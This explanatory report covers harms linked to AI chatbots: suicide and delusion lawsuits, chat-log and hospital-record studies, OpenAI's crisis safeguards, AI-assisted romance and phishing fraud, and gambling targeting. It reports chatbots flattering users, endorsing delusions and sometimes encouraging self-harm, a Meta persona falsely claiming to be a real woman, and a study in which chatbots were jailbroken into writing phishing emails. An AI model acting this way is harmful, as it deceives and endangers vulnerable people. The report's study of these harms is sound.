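Commercial pressure works against these remedies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI has since let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. This control is harmless if it changes only the tone, which OpenAI could check by turning warmth up to the maximum and counting how often ChatGPT still tells users that they are wrong.

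## Suicides and delusions after long chatbot conversations

Some people have died by suicide or developed delusions after weeks or months of talking to a chatbot, and their families often blame the product. The evidence comes from lawsuits, chat logs, patient records and company figures, not controlled trials. The lawsuits are the best-known source, but they combine families' allegations, companies' admissions and the few findings courts have made.

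### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, together with its two founders and Google. She alleged that he died as a result of extensive and deeply intimate conversations with the app's chatbots (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Other families then sued, some alleging that chatbots had sent their children sexual content or encouraged self-harm.

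The company argued that the US constitution's protection of free speech covered what its chatbots wrote. The judge rejected this argument and let most of Garcia's claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then provide a remedy, so the ruling did not determine why Sewell died.

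A court is now unlikely to answer that question. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Companies settle for many reasons, including legal costs and bad publicity, so the settlement isn't an admission that the app caused his death.

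### Character.AI after it ended open-ended chat for teenagers

Character.AI responded to the lawsuits by adding pop-ups that directed users to mental health resources. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Teenagers could still use the app to create one-off stories or videos.

A year later, on 12 October 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It hopes to sell the business by the end of the year and says it will otherwise shut the platform down. Disney has agreed to pay $20 million to license some of the company's intellectual property, which should keep the app running in the meantime. It is hard to tell how much the loss of teenage chat contributed to the bankruptcy, because the company also faced much larger competitors and its founders had left for Google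 in 2024.

Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and the privacy of users' data. A buyer could acquire years of intimate conversations from the app's users, who number more than 20 million a month according to the coalition's notice, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

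No published study seems to have examined how the ban affected teenagers' health. Some may have spent more time with friends, while others may have moved to a different chatbot or lied about their age. The company could count how many accounts changed their stated age after the announcement, but only a survey or health records could show whether the teenagers who left were better off.

### Raine v. OpenAI

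Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on 26 August. Bloomberg Government called it the first suit of its kind against the company. They allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and, when he spoke about his mental health, systematically isolated him from the people who loved him.

In its formal answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that he broke the terms of use, and that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. No court has tested these claims or those of his parents.

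On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged on its website that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows longer. The statement concerns the product in general and doesn't establish what happened in Adam's case, but the families' complaints are about long conversations.

In January 2026 a judge ordered that 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The cases concern GPT-4o and share questions of law and fact, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers by August. At the start of December 2026 the families were still pursuing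 their claims in San Francisco, and no judge or jury had found that ChatGPT caused a death.

One of the parents involved is Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died. Habib told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) that "eudaimonia", a Greek philosophical term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes the conversations convinced Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The count doesn't establish whether Mathias or the chatbot kept returning to the theme, but a court with the full logs could find out.

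State governments have also begun to sue. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the suits are closer to one set of allegations than to eight separate investigations.

### How a long conversation can reinforce a false belief

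A delusion is a belief that a person holds firmly despite contrary evidence. It is one symptom of psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality and may also hallucinate or think in a disorganised way. News reports often call delusions that develop alongside heavy chatbot use "AI psychosis", but the literature review *The Parallel Consultation* points out that this is not an established diagnosis.

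In a hypothetical case, a man who works on an invention at night begins to suspect he has found an error in modern physics. He asks a chatbot whether the idea could be important. The chatbot, whose training has rewarded agreement, restates the idea more clearly than he did and calls it promising. He takes the clearer version as confirmation and asks what it implies. The chatbot supplies consequences, technical names and a plan for contacting scientists.

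A language model processes the whole conversation before it writes each reply. The conversation now includes the theory and the earlier praise, which makes similar replies more likely. If the product keeps a memory between conversations, the theory will still be there the next evening. Meanwhile, the man's wife says she is worried about him, and his colleagues change the subject. The chatbot's replies sound interested at any hour, so he talks to it more and to them less.

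Some simple arithmetic shows how far this could take him even if he reasons carefully. Suppose he starts by giving his theory a 5% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 19. He assumes that the chatbot agrees with 80% of good ideas and 40% of bad ones. Each time it agrees, he should then update his odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (0.8 ÷ 0.4) = old odds × 2

Suppose also that he trusts his friends' judgement enough to divide the odds by four whenever one of them doubts the theory.

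| What he hears | His confidence in the theory |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Five agreements from the chatbot | 63% |
| Ten agreements from the chatbot | 98% |
| Five agreements from the chatbot and doubts from two friends | 10% |

He wrongly assumes that the chatbot agrees with good ideas more often than bad ones. If it agrees with 80% of both, its agreement is no evidence, and his confidence should still be 5%. He also counts ten agreements as ten independent opinions, although the model had already processed the earlier ones when it produced the later ones. The last row shows why it matters if he stops hearing from his friends, since they were the only people lowering his confidence.

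Real delusions involve much more than this, including fear, lack of sleep and illness. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose what they call a provisional mechanism, in which a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits combine with the chatbot's flattery and factual errors.

### What the chat logs contain

The closest look at these conversations is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, in which Jared Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. They recruited people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, many through a support group and others through referrals from journalists. They left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. The study can therefore describe what happens in such conversations, but not how common they are or whether similar exchanges leave other people unharmed.

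About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved discussions of whether AI is conscious. Four people felt they had supernatural powers, and three felt that someone was watching them. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that their insight was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions of dollars. The chatbots presented themselves as conscious or as having feelings in 21% of messages.

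Some users manually carried their beliefs from one conversation to the next. One participant asked the chatbot for a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted the message into new conversations and refined it each time. The chatbot replied that the user had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding". Another participant began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe the chatbot was a conscious version of one of the characters.

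The logs also show that in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was conscious. This fits a feedback loop between user and chatbot, but it doesn't establish which of them drove it. Moore and colleagues are investigating that separately.

The researchers checked by hand every message that seemed to express suicidal or violent thoughts. In response to the 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot acknowledged the person's pain in 66% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. In response to the 82 messages about violence towards others, it encouraged the user in about a third of cases, although one passage of the paper gives 17%. One participant died by suicide while messaging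 the chatbot.

The other figures are less certain because an AI model labelled most of the messages. In a sample of 560, its labels matched those chosen by the majority of human reviewers 78% of the time. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats and GPT-5 for 12%, though the researchers couldn't identify the model that nine participants had used. The researchers found flattery and delusional content in the GPT-5 chats too.

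### Patients and their records

*Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, *The Lancet Psychiatry*, 2026) reviewed existing evidence, including 20 media reports. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, had already seen patients with delusions that chatbots had endorsed. According to Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*, the paper concludes that chatbots might "validate or amplify delusional or grandiose content", especially in people already vulnerable to psychosis.

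Journalists choose cases that are dramatic and in which someone is willing to talk, so 20 news stories cannot show who is typically affected. Some of the same cases may also be in the chat-log study, since some of its participants had featured in prominent reporting. One person could therefore appear in a newspaper, a review and a study of logs, and be counted as three separate cases.

Patient records are less exposed to this problem. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for AI-related words in the notes of patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. They then read the matches and sorted 73 patients into three groups.

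| Group | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 |
| Delusions about AI, with no record of chatbot use | 28 | 8 |
| Ordinary chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 |

The first group makes up 0.013% of all the patients, or about one in 7,700. That is probably an undercount, since a case appears only if the patient mentioned a chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing or emerging symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases. It seemed to have triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

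The high share of first episodes suggests that people are especially vulnerable when psychosis is just beginning. But a first psychotic episode was usually not the patient's first psychiatric illness. Of the 28 patients, 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. Clinicians may also ask more about recent habits when someone becomes psychotic for the first time, and a person whose thinking has begun to change may turn to a chatbot because of it.

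The presence of AI in a patient's delusion is weak evidence that a chatbot caused the delusion. Among the Vanderbilt patients, as many had delusions about AI without any recorded chatbot use as had psychosis that a chatbot seemed to worsen. People have long built delusions around the technology of their day. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 description of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them through invisible wires.

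Twenty-four of the 28 cases dated from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The model strongly flattered people, so it may have contributed, but the period after its release made up more than half of the time the study covered. Chatbot use also grew rapidly over those years, as did doctors' awareness of the problem. The study cannot separate these explanations, and its researchers say that it cannot establish causation.

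A Danish team searched thousands of psychiatric records in a similar way and found cases in which chatbots had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or worsened eating disorders, according to PsyPost. Moore and colleagues report that a chatbot may have harmed 38 patients. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors describe a patient whose chatbot endorsed delusions. They considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

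### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI has far more data than any hospital. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the shares of users who show signs of a crisis or of unusual attachment in a given week. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a new total of more than 900 million weekly users but does not revise these shares. If the shares were unchanged, they would correspond to the following numbers of people.

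| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (an abnormally elevated, overactive state) | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |

The categories overlap, so the rows should not be added together. OpenAI also warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can alter the estimates considerably, and that its detectors wrongly flag some people. The detectors presumably also miss some people who describe their plans in euphemisms.

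These numbers measure how many ChatGPT users are in distress, and many of those people would be in distress without it. News reports sometimes treat the numbers as a count of people whom ChatGPT has harmed. A crisis helpline would record a far higher share of suicidal callers without having caused their suicidal thoughts. In the US government's annual survey on drug use and health, about 5% of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among them.

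The same reasoning applies to deaths. The World Health Organization's figures imply that about 9 people per 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 81,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users would die by suicide annually even if the product had no effect, and some would have used it in their last days. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, it would cause about 800 additional deaths, an increase nobody could detect in the total. A list of cases therefore can't show whether ChatGPT raises the overall rate, and even if that rate looks normal, a better design might have prevented hundreds of deaths.

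Emotional attachment is a partial exception, because nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it. But some of these people might otherwise have become attached to a companion app or an online game. Others might have depended on a friend, which could have been better or worse for them.

### What would show that a chatbot was the cause

In an individual case, the most useful evidence is the order of events. A causal explanation would be fairly convincing if dated logs and medical records showed that the user had been well beforehand, that the belief first appeared in a chatbot's reply, and that it faded when the conversations stopped. It would be stronger if the symptoms returned when the person went back to the chatbot. Lawsuits can reveal such records, but only for people whose families sue.

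Researchers could study many people admitted to hospital in a crisis and check whether each person used chatbots more in the week before admission than in an ordinary week some months earlier. Comparing patients with themselves removes differences between people, such as a family history of illness. It would not rule out that the crisis had already begun and caused the heavier use.

Changes that companies make for their own reasons can help separate the effects of chatbots from those of existing illness. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, 18-year-olds kept access to it, although they are otherwise much like the 17-year-olds who lost it. If emergency visits for self-harm then fell among 17-year-olds but not among 18-year-olds, illness alone could hardly explain the difference. Only a large effect would show up, because most teenagers of either age were not using the app. OpenAI's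 removal of GPT-4o in February 2026 could be studied in a similar way, since the company knows who was still using it.

Companies could also randomise safeguards without exposing anyone to a worse product than they already have. Half of users in distress could get the existing response and half a new one that the company hopes will work better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000, researchers would need to follow about 4.8 million people in each group for a year, so it would be more practical to measure helpline calls, hospital visits and users' own accounts a week later.

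Almost all of this depends on data that companies hold. Moore and colleagues ask the companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and health authorities, much as drug makers report suspected side effects.

### People who say a chatbot helped them stay alive

Other users credit chatbots with stopping their suicidal thoughts. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them (3%) said it had done this.

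This evidence deserves to be taken seriously, because people who were about to harm themselves and stopped are well placed to describe what happened. But the survey had no comparison group, and suicidal crises often pass. It also included only people who were alive and still using the app, so it could not have recorded a death that Replika contributed to. Replika has reported more than 40 million users, but applying the 3% to all of them and concluding that the app relieved the suicidal thoughts of 1.2 million people would be as unsound as treating everyone in OpenAI's figures as a victim.

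The students' accounts and the bereaved parents' accounts can both be true. A chatbot that is always available may help one person through a bad night and draw another further away from their family. Nobody knows which happens more often. Even if the benefits were larger, the deaths would still matter to a designer, who may be able to change the features that cause harm without losing the ones that help.

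### Do crisis safeguards work?

The usual safeguard is to train the model to recognise danger, respond with sympathy and refer the user to a helpline. OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025 with help from more than 170 clinicians and tested the updated model on conversations it chose for their difficulty. The table shows how often each version's replies met the company's standards. The last column gives clinicians' comparison of the updated model with GPT-4o.

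| Topic | GPT-5 of August 2025 | Updated GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The improvement is substantial, and the clinicians' judgement supports it. It also shows how poorly the model released only two months earlier handled psychosis and mania. OpenAI wrote the standards and trained the model to meet them, so its automated scores may overstate the improvement. Clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable.

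Tests of single replies may miss the cases that matter most. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that users drift into delusion or crisis over days or weeks, sometimes without any single reply looking unsafe. OpenAI reports that its latest models at the time stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. It has since added safety summaries to ChatGPT, meant to help it detect a risk of self-harm or violence that becomes clear only over time. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the newer GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas.

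None of these tests measures what happens to the user. A model can provide the right helpline number to someone who never calls it. Many of the people in the chat-log study went through repeated crises while messaging, which led Moore and colleagues to doubt that helpline numbers are enough for everyone. The Raine case gives further reason for doubt. If ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times, as OpenAI says in its defence, the safeguard worked as designed each time but did not prevent his death.

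Other safeguards involve another person. OpenAI's parental controls can notify parents about a teenager in distress, and in February 2026 the company announced a feature that lets adults name someone to alert. This could counteract the isolation that the Raines describe, provided users choose a contact while they are well. Doctors can also ask patients directly about chatbots, and the case report on the patient with mania suggests agreeing with patients on limits to chatbot use during acute illness.

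Moore and colleagues suggest that trained crisis responders could join the chat. Therabot's trial had a similar arrangement, with staff ready to step in, but it had only 106 users. If a responder spent half an hour with each of the 1.35 million people who may show signs of suicidal planning on ChatGPT in a week, OpenAI would need about 19,000 full-time staff. The company could start with the small number of users who return to the subject day after day, since a helpline message has evidently not helped them.

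## Fraud against older people and the targeting of gamblers

Fraudsters intend to exploit the people they talk to, and AI can supply the patience and fluent writing this takes. The companies that families have sued over suicides and delusions, by contrast, did not want their users to come to harm. Gambling operators fall between these two groups because their business is legal but they can profit from customers who are unable to stop.

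### Romance fraud with an AI partner

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster befriends or courts someone online for weeks or months and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked inside such operations in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of trafficking. Junior workers find targets and win their trust, and senior staff then take the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% did the junior work, which consists mostly of text conversations that follow a detailed playbook.

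From late 2024 the researchers also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 they interviewed said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Trafficked workers were still cheaper than the software, and the bosses trusted only their most skilled staff with the final stage.

The researchers then tested whether AI could win people's trust by itself. For a week, 22 people, mostly from a university community, spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each of two new acquaintances. They believed both were human, but one was an AI agent instructed to deny it was an AI. The conversations were friendly, not romantic. On the last day, each acquaintance asked the participant to install a harmless app.

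Participants trusted the AI more than the human, and 46% installed the AI's app, compared with 18% who installed the human's. They also sent most of their messages to the AI, and one described talking to it as "almost addictive".

The difference between those percentages is six people, ten compared with four. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and some participants may have had more use for the productivity app. The human partners had only six hours of training and lacked both a professional scammer's experience and a trafficked worker's fear of punishment. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. The trial is reasonable evidence that an AI can pass as a friend for a week, but weak evidence that it would outperform an experienced scammer.

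When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It could also mean that people can recognise an AI once they know they may be talking to one, in which case a warning beforehand might help. But some participants grew suspicious during the week, and nearly all of them ended up believing their partner was human.

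Automation could also make more people worth defrauding. Scammers currently drop targets who seem poor or sceptical, because every conversation takes a worker's time. Suppose weeks of conversation with one target cost $200 in labour and a successful scam brings in $10,000. The scammer breaks even if 2% of targets pay. If AI cut the cost to $10, the scammer would break even at 0.1% and could profitably pursue many people whom scammers now ignore. Scam operations might then need fewer trafficked workers, so automation could reduce trafficking while exposing more people to fraud.

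### Phishing emails sent to older volunteers

Phishing is simpler than romance fraud. The criminal sends a message that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or giving away personal details. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) describe a test they ran with Reuters journalists on 108 older volunteers in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails written by AI chatbots, and anyone who clicked a link saw a page explaining the study.

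Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked. The researchers sent 268 emails, so about 4.5% of them succeeded. With so few people, the true share of volunteers who would click could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%.

According to MediaPost, the reporters generated several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to fool someone, as a criminal group might. Five of the nine drew clicks. However, the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which probably made them more careful. Clicking also doesn't mean losing money, since a real victim would usually have to enter a password or make a payment next.

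The test had no emails written by people, so it can't show whether AI made the fraud more effective. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) did make that comparison, though not specifically with older people. Emails that AI had researched and written for each recipient got clicks from 54%, the same as emails by human experts, while control emails got 12%. The main advantage for a criminal is therefore probably cost, because AI can write thousands of personal emails in a day, far more than an expert can.

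### How much older people lose

In complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion in 2025, 59% more than the year before (*2025 IC3 Report*, 2026). The average loss was $38,500, and more than 12,000 people lost over $100,000.

| Complaints from people aged 60 and over, 2025 | Number | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 201,266 | $7.75 billion |
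| Investment fraud | 16,926 | $3.52 billion |
| Fake technical or customer support | 21,333 | $1.04 billion |
| Romance fraud and similar confidence tricks | 10,188 | $584 million |
| Any type, with a mention of AI | 3,143 | $352 million |

Complaints that mention AI account for less than 5% of these losses, but victims can report only what they noticed. Among people of all ages, such complaints made up $19 million of the $929 million lost to romance and confidence fraud, or about 2%. That small share is hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which every insider who was asked about AI said they used ChatGPT daily. The FBI suggests that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved. Nobody knows the true share, or how many of these scams would have failed without AI.

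The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects consumers' complaints separately, and in its data older people's reported losses rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024. Because most fraud goes unreported, the agency estimates that the real total for 2024 was between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*.

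The FTC's figures also show that older people reported losing money at a lower rate than younger adults, which complicates the idea that they are easy to fool. When they did lose money, they typically lost much more. The lower rate may mean that they are better at spotting fraud, or more willing to report an attempt that failed. The size of a loss matters more to a retired person than to a 30-year-old, who has decades to earn the money back.

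### Depression, suicide and lost independence

*Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization* (Bai, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of people who had been defrauded. Victims tended to have more depression and anxiety than other people. Many blamed themselves and felt ashamed, and shame stopped some from seeking help. In interviews, victims of romance fraud described a double loss, because the partner they had trusted never existed.

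Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so a selection effect is possible. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* cites research in which more depressed people were more susceptible to fraud, so depression could come first and the fraud could then make it worse. A Chinese study that followed people over time found that fraud predicted a later fall in their trust in others, but trust is not a measure of illness.

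Bai and colleagues conclude that betrayal explains victims' distress better than the amount of money lost. But *Financial Fraud, Mental Health, and Quality of Life*, a Madrid survey they cite in support, found that people's mental health was worse the more the fraud had damaged their family's finances. This dose-response relationship is some evidence that fraud causes the distress. The Madrid frauds included mis-sold savings products and abusive mortgages, so money may matter more in those cases and betrayal more in romance fraud. *National Elder Mistreatment Study Wave II* (Hernandez-Tejada et al., 2019), a survey of 774 older Americans, offers some support for the role of betrayal. It found that financial mistreatment was associated with depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and that the link with depression was especially strong when the culprit was a relative.

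Evidence on suicide is sparser. Bai and colleagues found one population study, from South Korea, in which exposure to fraud was associated with a higher risk of suicide among older people. An FBI programme contacts people who are losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud. In 2025 it notified 3,780 victims of all ages and referred 38, or 1%, to a specialist for suicide intervention. These victims had often just learned that their savings were gone, so the figure probably reflects a time of especially high risk.

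The number of victims who lose their independence is even harder to estimate. None of the outcomes listed for the 21 studies measures this loss directly, for instance by counting moves into a care home, but there are indirect signs. Some victims withdraw from other people and avoid banking or going online. The FBI stopped one person from selling her house to invest $500,000, and others from sending scammers money meant for their own medical treatment. *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims?* cites studies linking financial fraud to more hospital stays and earlier death. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* cites research in which financial exploitation came before cognitive decline, but undiagnosed early dementia could already have impaired victims' judgement about money.

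Fraud could cause many cases of illness even if it harmed the health of only a small share of victims. The first of these papers cites an estimate that 5.4% of older people living at home without cognitive impairment experience financial fraud each year, or 54,000 per million. If one in twenty of those victims became depressed as a result, there would be 2,700 extra cases of depression a year per million people in this group.

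### A chatbot that claimed to be a real woman

Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired man from New Jersey with cognitive impairments, died after setting out to meet a chatbot. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reports that he had exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta persona that was a variant of one the company had created with the celebrity influencer Kendall Jenner. The chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address.

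According to IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?*, his daughter begged him to stay at home, but he left in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train. He fell in a car park near a station, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. His daughter told Reuters that she could understand a company trying to hold someone's attention, but "for a bot to say 'Come visit me' is insane", according to The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*.

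Meta declined to comment on the circumstances of the death. IBTimes UK quotes a spokesperson as saying that the persona was not Jenner and did not claim to be her. The statement does not address the claim that mattered to Wongbandue, that he was talking to a woman who was waiting for him.

The chatbot's role is easier to trace here than in the suicide cases. The fall was an accident, but he was hurrying to a station at night because of the chatbot's invitation. His impairment also contributed, since a healthy adult might have dismissed the same messages.

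Wongbandue's conversation with the chatbot followed much the same course as a romance scam, with affection, assurances that the other party was real and then a request, although nobody was trying to rob him. Companion apps also use affection to keep users, but most of their users know that they are talking to software. Wongbandue apparently did not, and the chatbot falsely answered that it was real when the truth could have kept him at home.

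Other companies' models also failed to disclose that they were AI when told to play a person. Gressel and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a human persona and asked each one five direct questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times each. None of the answers disclosed that the model was an AI. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. A developer could prevent this particular harm without making a chatbot less friendly, by training it never to claim to be human when someone sincerely asks and never to invite anyone to a physical address.

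### Betting offers and prediction models

Online gambling companies know when each customer bets, how much they deposit and what they do after losing. *AI and interactive gambling* (2026), a report by Australia's media regulator, ACMA, covers how licensed operators use AI to set odds and personalise promotions. The Straight, an Australian news site, explains that operators feed betting histories and payment records into models that predict customers' behaviour, then use the predictions to tailor offers. It quotes the report's warning that companies may put revenue ahead of reducing harm.

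A model can single out people with a gambling problem without anyone intending it. Suppose a betting company can send customers an offer that costs it $10. The model predicts that the offer will increase losses by $5 for a casual customer and by $40 for a customer trying to win back money lost the night before. A system rewarded for profit will send the offer only to the second customer. It doesn't need a concept of addiction to do this, just as the chatbots trained on simulated users' approval didn't need a concept of vulnerability to single out vulnerable users.

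It is less clear how often this happens. IAGR's *Leveraging AI to protect people who gamble*, from an international association of gambling regulators, describes AI sending a limited-time offer after a losing streak as something the technology can do, not as a documented case. The Australian report similarly cites stakeholders' concern that AI promotions may intensify harmful gambling. *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* cites research in which people with a current or past gambling disorder often received several marketing messages a day, many of which they found personally tailored. This shows that offers reach people at risk, but not that a model determined when they were sent, because a company that contacted its biggest spenders would reach many of the same people. To find out, a regulator could ask operators for their records of when offers were sent and when losses occurred, and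 compare the times.

There is better evidence that the same data can identify people with gambling problems. PwC's *Remote Gambling Research* (2017) analysed the accounts of about 10,000 customers and concluded that operators could already detect problem gamblers accurately, using 22 markers. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field* describes a later study of online casino players. Given one problem gambler and one other customer picked at random, the better of two models would rate the problem gambler as riskier 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other models could predict high-risk gambling from a customer's first seven days.

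A score of 0.73 is too crude for closing people's accounts, but it may be good enough for deciding who should get no free bets, since a customer wrongly denied them loses very little. A company that has the model could make this change immediately, though it would lose some revenue.

Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka, in *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm*, note that some duty-of-care rules already oblige operators to identify customers with gambling problems, and that online operators often use algorithms for this. Outsiders struggle to judge how well these algorithms work, and *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (2025) calls for shared tests. Detection is also useful only if effective help follows. Britain's Gambling Commission considers that the evidence on safer-gambling tools and self-exclusion, in which people ask operators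 to bar them, still needs strengthening.

### Protections and what they ask of the victim

Warnings and training depend most on the person at risk. The FTC's "Pass It On" campaign gives older people material about scams to share with friends and family, which is cheap and treats them as capable adults. But the person has to remember the advice weeks later and apply it to someone they have come to love or trust. Some of the volunteers in the phishing study belonged to a computer club, so they were familiar with the internet. Of the cryptocurrency fraud victims whom the FBI contacted in 2025, 78% did not know they were being defrauded.

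When an investigator calls, the victim only has to believe the caller. The FBI estimates that its calls saved those 3,780 people about $226 million, or roughly $60,000 each. That figure depends on a guess about how much more they would have sent, but some cases are fairly clear. In one, agents stopped a man from cashing out $750,000 of his pension savings. Scammers also impersonate the authorities, so some victims will reasonably distrust a genuine call.

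To have a payment frozen after it is sent, the victim must realise what has happened and report it quickly. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze $65 million sent by people aged 60 and over, and succeeded with about half. The $65 million was less than 1% of the losses older people reported.

A bank can delay or refuse a suspicious payment before the victim notices the fraud. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked on one of the test emails told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but that his bank had declined the transaction. Delays inconvenience customers making honest payments, and some will resent a bank questioning how they spend their own money. Bank delays also do less to stop cryptocurrency transfers, which don't have to pass through a bank. More than half of older people's reported losses in 2025 involved cryptocurrency, although many victims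 must first have moved money out of a bank account to buy it.

Platforms could detect scams without asking anything of the victim, but Gressel and colleagues found that three widely used filters identified none of 250 invented romance-baiting conversations as scams. The few messages that the filters flagged were harmless. One of the filters caught 98% of fake tax demands, which contain threats and urgency. A romance scam consists mostly of kind messages, so a filter would have to track the whole relationship and detect, for example, rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. Scammers also soon move their targets to encrypted apps, where platforms can't read the messages. A platform might do better to look for accounts that contact large numbers of strangers.

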